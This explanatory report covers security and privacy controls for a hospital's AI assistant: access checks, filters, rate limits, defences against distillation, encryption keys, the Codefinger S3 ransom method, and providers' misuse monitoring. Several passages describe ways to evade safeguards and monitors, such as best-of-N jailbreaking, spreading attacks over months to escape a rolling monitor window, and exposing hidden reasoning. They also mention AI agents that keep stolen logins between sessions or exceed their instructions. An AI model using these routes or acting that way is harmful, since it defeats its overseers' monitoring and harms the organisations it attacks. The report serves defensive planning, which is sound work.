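Our hospital can go further because it controls both ends of the connection. It could wait until an answer is complete, pad it to one of a few standard lengths and send it all at once, but a nurse would then wait several seconds to read the first word. Sending all 5,000 employees' traffic through one VPN connection would also make individual conversations harder to separate, and it would avoid that delay.

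### Which controls reduce these losses?

| Control | What it helps protect | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Access checks before retrieval | Records in the search index | Refusals when permissions are out of date |
| Output filters | Records and harmful information | More computing, delays and some wrongly blocked answers |
| Rate limits per person | Large collections of records; model abilities | Interruptions to unusually heavy work |
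| Withholding token probabilities | Last-layer weights, and to some extent model abilities | Developers can't measure the model's confidence |
| Withholding detailed reasoning | Model abilities | Users can't check how the model reached its answer |
| Watermarks | Nothing directly, but they can help prove copying | Little noticeable loss of quality |

Access checks are the hospital's best protection because the model can't repeat a passage it never received. Each passage in the index should carry the patient's identity and a list of the staff who may read it. The search should apply the permissions of the person asking before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, it may have nothing left to answer with. A doctor covering another ward in an emergency will sometimes need access that the list doesn't give her, so the hospital should let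 her override the check and should review each override afterwards.

These checks don't cover facts stored in the weights. The hospital should therefore keep facts about patients in the index and use fine-tuning to teach the model style and medical vocabulary, preferably from records with identifying details removed.

An output filter can catch some of what the access checks miss. The best recent evidence comes from filters for dangerous content, which AI companies have tested more than filters for leaked records. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter that reads the question and answer together. This filter cut successful attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards by more than half, but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic reduced the computing needed by having a simpler filter screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a more accurate filter.

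A hospital could copy that design, using one filter that takes little compute to look for patients' identifiers and a second to check whether the user may see them. Their task would be harder than that of Anthropic's filter, because the same sentence can be a proper answer to one doctor and a breach when sent to another. The filters would also miss reworded details. The hospital would have to either delay the text while the filters check it or accept that the user may see a few words before the filters stop the rest.

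Rate limits work badly when accounts are easy to create. The figures in Anthropic's June letter average about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, which many honest customers exceed. At Alibaba's later peak, the average was about 860 per account per day, which is easier to notice. Banning accounts helps only briefly because resellers can replace them. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for patterns across accounts, such as new ones that immediately reach their maximum usage, and sharing the findings between companies. Anthropic also makes some customers whose activity looks suspicious prove their identity.

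The hospital is in a better position because it knows who its employees are and gives each of them one login. It can limit how many different patients each person asks about in a day, with a higher limit for an emergency doctor than for a billing clerk. This would stop somebody from copying thousands of records through the assistant, but not from looking up a neighbour.

Withholding token probabilities blocks the cheapest ways of calculating weights, but it doesn't prevent distillation. The Chinese companies found Claude's text worth collecting even without the probabilities.

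Withholding reasoning seems to help more. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full version. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Attackers can also switch models, as Zhipu's staff did when safeguards on Fable frustrated their attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. They turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

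These measures can raise costs for honest developers. Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed it, because attackers used such edits to expose the reasoning. Developers whose software makes these edits can tell the service to drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

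The agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers is riskier. If a provider wrongly suspected a hospital, the hospital's doctors could receive worse answers without knowing it. A refusal would be much safer because the doctors could look elsewhere. Any hospital that buys a hosted model should ask whether the provider does this and require it to refuse openly instead.

Watermarks can give a company evidence that somebody trained a model on its answers. The server uses a secret key to favour certain tokens slightly wherever several would fit, and anyone with the key can test for the pattern in a long enough text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that traces of the pattern survive in a student model, meaning one trained on the watermarked answers. If the student's weights were public, the test could detect the copying even when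 only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The chance of such a strong signal arising by accident was less than 1 in 100,000. Google tested its own watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings. A watermark gives the hospital's patients almost no protection, because a diagnosis fits in one sentence, which is too short to test, and a clerk can retell it in his own words.

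## What do the controls cost, and do they conflict with monitoring for misuse?

If a hospital controls its own wrapping key and somebody deletes it by mistake, the provider can't recover the data because it never had a copy of the key. OpenAI calls such data "irretrievable by design". An OpenAI customer that wants to stop using its own key has to start a new workspace and leave the encrypted data behind.

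A mistake in the key policy can do similar damage. An administrator tidying the policy might remove the statement that gives the hospital's AWS account control of the key. The AI provider's access may then continue, but nobody at the hospital could repair the policy or cancel that access without AWS's help.

The hospital could also give the wrong party access to its key. Anthropic's *Configure Google Cloud KMS for CMEK* tells customers to grant access only to the account address published there, and never to one that arrives by email or chat. Otherwise, an attacker posing as Anthropic's onboarding team could get permission to decrypt. The attacker would still need the encrypted files, but might already have them from a stolen backup.

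The harm from losing a key depends on what the key protected. The hospital can retrain its adapter and recompute its embeddings from the patient records, but it can't recreate the records. It should keep a backup of the records under a different key, in an account with different administrators, even though this adds another copy to guard.

### Extortion with the attacker's own key

Someone who steals a cloud login can use encryption against the owner without touching the owner's key. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes a ransom campaign by a group it named Codefinger. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, identified two victims. SC Media reported that both were software developers who built on AWS.

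The attack used an ordinary feature of Amazon S3 that lets customers supply their own encryption key with each request. AWS uses the key and then forgets it. Codefinger worked in four steps:

1. It found AWS logins that had leaked and could read and write the victim's files.
2. It generated an AES-256 key and had S3 rewrite the files encrypted under that key.
3. It set the files to delete themselves within seven days.
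4. It left a note in each folder with a Bitcoin address and a warning not to change the account's permissions.

AWS's log kept only a fingerprint of the key, which can't be turned back into the key, so Halcyon concluded that victims couldn't recover the data without paying. That is true of the encrypted copy, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier copy of any overwritten file. Versioning fails if the stolen login can also delete old versions, so the hospital should reserve that permission for a separate account.

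A customer-managed key wouldn't have stopped Codefinger if the stolen login had permission to use it. A cap on outbound traffic wouldn't have helped either, since the files never left AWS. The rule described earlier that refuses hospital logins from unexpected networks would have worked better, because the attackers used the logins from outside.

Halcyon advised customers to forbid customer-supplied keys wherever they don't need them, which takes one condition in an access policy. It also recommended disabling unused logins and watching for bulk encryption or sudden changes to deletion rules. AWS mainly advised customers to replace permanent logins stored in code and configuration files with temporary ones. It also said it notifies customers when it learns of exposed logins and can restrict those logins. Halcyon expected other criminals to copy the method and warned that all the major clouds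 have similar features.

### Delays, outages and missing features

The delay from a customer-managed key is usually small. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the round trip to the customer's key management service could add "a small amount of latency" to reading or writing stored data, and recommended keeping keys close to its American servers. A round trip from Ohio to a key in Frankfurt would take at least 70 milliseconds, because light needs that long to cover the distance in optical fibre. Someone opening a single conversation wouldn't notice the delay, but a program opening thousands of old ones one by one would slow down. Location was a bigger problem than speed for European customers, because in June Anthropic supported only keys in US regions.

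A KMS outage can stop an application completely. To the provider, a KMS that has failed looks much like one whose owner has withdrawn permission, since neither returns a data key. OpenAI holds data keys in memory for only an hour. If the hospital's KMS failed for 40 minutes, staff might find only that some older conversations wouldn't open. If it failed for three hours, the workspace would be unusable for at least two of them. Keeping data keys longer would help, but also delay revocation.

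The hospital's own inference server would keep answering requests, as it does after a revocation, but if it crashed, it couldn't load its weights again until the KMS recovered. The hospital can keep a second server running with the weights loaded, but that means paying for more GPUs and having another machine to shut down in an incident.

Customers also lose features. Anthropic's strictest arrangements switch several off, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's system for monitoring conversations that the customer stores, the losses include:

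- **Batch jobs.** Anthropic refuses new ones, so the hospital couldn't submit a large set of letters for processing overnight.
- **Managed agents.** Anthropic won't run sessions of its hosted agents.
- **Structured outputs.** These force an answer into a fixed format, such as the fields of a referral form. They stop working with Anthropic's most capable models if the customer adds its own key.

Other features keep working, but the protection doesn't cover them. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its interface to block them. For example, a hospital engineer who ran code in Anthropic's sandbox might see no error, even though Anthropic can keep that sandbox's data for up to 30 days. The hospital would have to block the feature in its own software.

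A workspace also can't move easily from one key to another. Anthropic's customers have to create a new workspace and migrate their data. OpenAI can change the key on a ChatGPT workspace, but the older data stays locked, so users can open only some of their conversations.

Staff have to maintain the lists of who may use the key and which networks may reach it. Some organisations on Google Cloud forbid granting permissions to outside accounts, so Google rejects Anthropic's account until an administrator makes an exception. If the hospital also restricts its key by network address, somebody has to update the list whenever the provider's addresses change, and a missed update would look like an outage.

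### Why providers want to keep conversations

Many business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. An automatic filter can check each request as it arrives, but the provider has nothing to review afterwards. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability.

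The argument for this rule is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a subtler example from Aleah Houze, an OpenAI executive. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

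Monitoring can also protect the customer. When a thief uses a stolen hospital login, each request looks normal on its own, and a change in the account's behaviour over several days may be the only clue.

Customers mostly accepted this reasoning but couldn't let Anthropic's staff read their data. Law firms have privileged documents, banks have information that could move share prices, and drug companies have safety reports that only certain people may see. Our hospital must comply with medical confidentiality and the GDPR. Storing data with Anthropic also meant trusting another company with it, which can require customers to notify every client and rewrite contracts.

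The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had predicted in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

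### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. The system went into public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It moves the stored conversations to the customer and leaves Anthropic's software to search them:

1. A member of staff uses Claude, and the prompt and answer go into cloud storage that the customer controls.
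2. The customer can encrypt them under its own key, and sets the access policy and audit logging.
3. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen logins, and agents that exceed their instructions.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers.
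5. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and neither company keeps a copy after the transfer. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that a customer has to turn on individually.

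Anthropic's software can still read conversations encrypted with the customer's key. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. If the hospital disabled the key, the monitoring would also stop, and Anthropic would have to choose between refusing service and running its most capable models without monitoring.

For a hospital that previously had zero retention, EFS also creates a store of sensitive data. If 5,000 employees each sent ten requests a day, after 30 days the store would hold 1.5 million prompts and their answers, many about patients. The hospital would need to guard it as carefully as its search index. Where an older or less capable model is good enough, zero retention is safer than any key because it leaves no stored data to decrypt.

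### What Anthropic can still preserve

Customers who let Anthropic store their conversations under a customer-managed key can lose control of some of those conversations. In rare cases, such as a confirmed safety violation, Anthropic re-encrypts the content under a different key so that an investigation can continue without the customer's key. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that either a human reviewer or an automated system can trigger this. Disabling the customer's key afterwards would not affect the preserved copy.

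The customer gets a record of the event within two business days, with one of a few published reasons. The same service records each time an Anthropic employee views covered content, giving the employee's department but not their name. It is a better source for these views than the KMS log, which can miss views that use a cached data key. It doesn't record automated reading.

It is less clear whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations under EFS. Anthropic says it may keep them for up to two years even under zero retention, a term it also uses for EFS. That seems to conflict with its promise to keep no copy after the transfer. The two-year rule may not apply to EFS, but a hospital should get written confirmation of that before it sends patient data.

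### How other arrangements compare

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It differs mainly in who learns about an alert. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company would receive the type and severity of the suspected activity and could use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer would get the full alert and could appeal by choosing to share the conversations.

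| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who runs the automated review | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged conversations, through a logged process |
| EFS, bought from Anthropic | The customer's cloud storage | Anthropic | No conversations |
| EFS on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | The customer's storage in the same cloud | AWS or Google | No conversations |
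| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys | OpenAI | Type and severity of the activity |

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for its staff to review, because American law requires it to report such material.

Microsoft was further behind as a host for Claude. In late November, EFS support for its Foundry platform was still "coming soon". On Bedrock or Google's managed service, the hospital wouldn't have to trust a second company with its conversations, which would simplify contracts, but the data would still be exposed to American legal orders.

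None of these schemes cover our hospital's own open-weight model. No outside provider reads its conversations or will notice a stolen login or a misbehaving agent, so the hospital has to do that monitoring itself.

### Does automated review catch enough?

Neither company gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system. The best public evidence supports the premise that attacks can spread across sessions. Anthropic's September report on misuse described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen logins between sessions. That explains why checking requests one at a time isn't enough, but it doesn't show that software would have caught the operation without human investigators.

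Anthropic says that a person still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. EFS gives this job to the customer, who now has to staff the queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes. If the hospital makes 50,000 requests a day, one false alarm per 1,000 would mean 50 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work, or two full-time reviewers every day. At one per 10,000, it would take under two hours. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and storing the text should cost little, so the reviewers could easily be the largest expense. They would also need permission to read patients' conversations, because the alerts don't contain enough information to judge a case.

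An attacker might avoid the monitor by spreading an attack over several months, so that the rolling window never holds enough of it at once. Anthropic hasn't said how long the window is or argued that 30 days of data is the amount detection requires. Separate storage could also make it harder to connect activity at two companies whose logins were stolen by the same thief. Anthropic justified retention by the need to compare accounts, but didn't say in its announcement whether EFS can compare them across customers.

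Sending alerts only to the customer works badly if the customer is misusing the model, or if the person misusing it runs the customer's security team. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can suspend the account. The drawback is that OpenAI may suspend an innocent customer based on a category label. A hospital researching a dangerous virus would then have to choose between losing the service and showing OpenAI its conversations.

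The DeepLearning.AI article, published soon after OpenAI's preview, made the most basic objection, that a promise to keep employees from seeing the data doesn't rule out the company's systems seeing it. Whoever controls the software decides what it looks for, and neither company had published its exact criteria or an independent audit. The article preferred the big cloud companies' simpler promise not to look without legal process, and disclosed that Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board. His position is some reason for caution about the comparison, but the objection is sound. Anthropic's list of targets is short today, but a customer would have little way of knowing if the software began searching for something else.

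The article also raised the question of whether a provider legally controls a log that is in the customer's storage but that the provider's software can open. Neither company had addressed this. During the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court told the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had no data of theirs to keep. A log that the provider can open is a harder case, because a litigant could argue, as with the CLOUD Act, that the ability to decrypt data amounts to control of it.

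Confidential computing could answer part of the sceptics' objection. The customer's key service could release a data key only to a version of the monitoring program that the customer or an auditor had checked. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, proposes using such technology so that safety review doesn't depend on routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are especially awkward because every change to the detection rules produces a new program for the customer to approve. The provider needs to change those rules quickly when attackers find a way round them, and may want to keep them secret.
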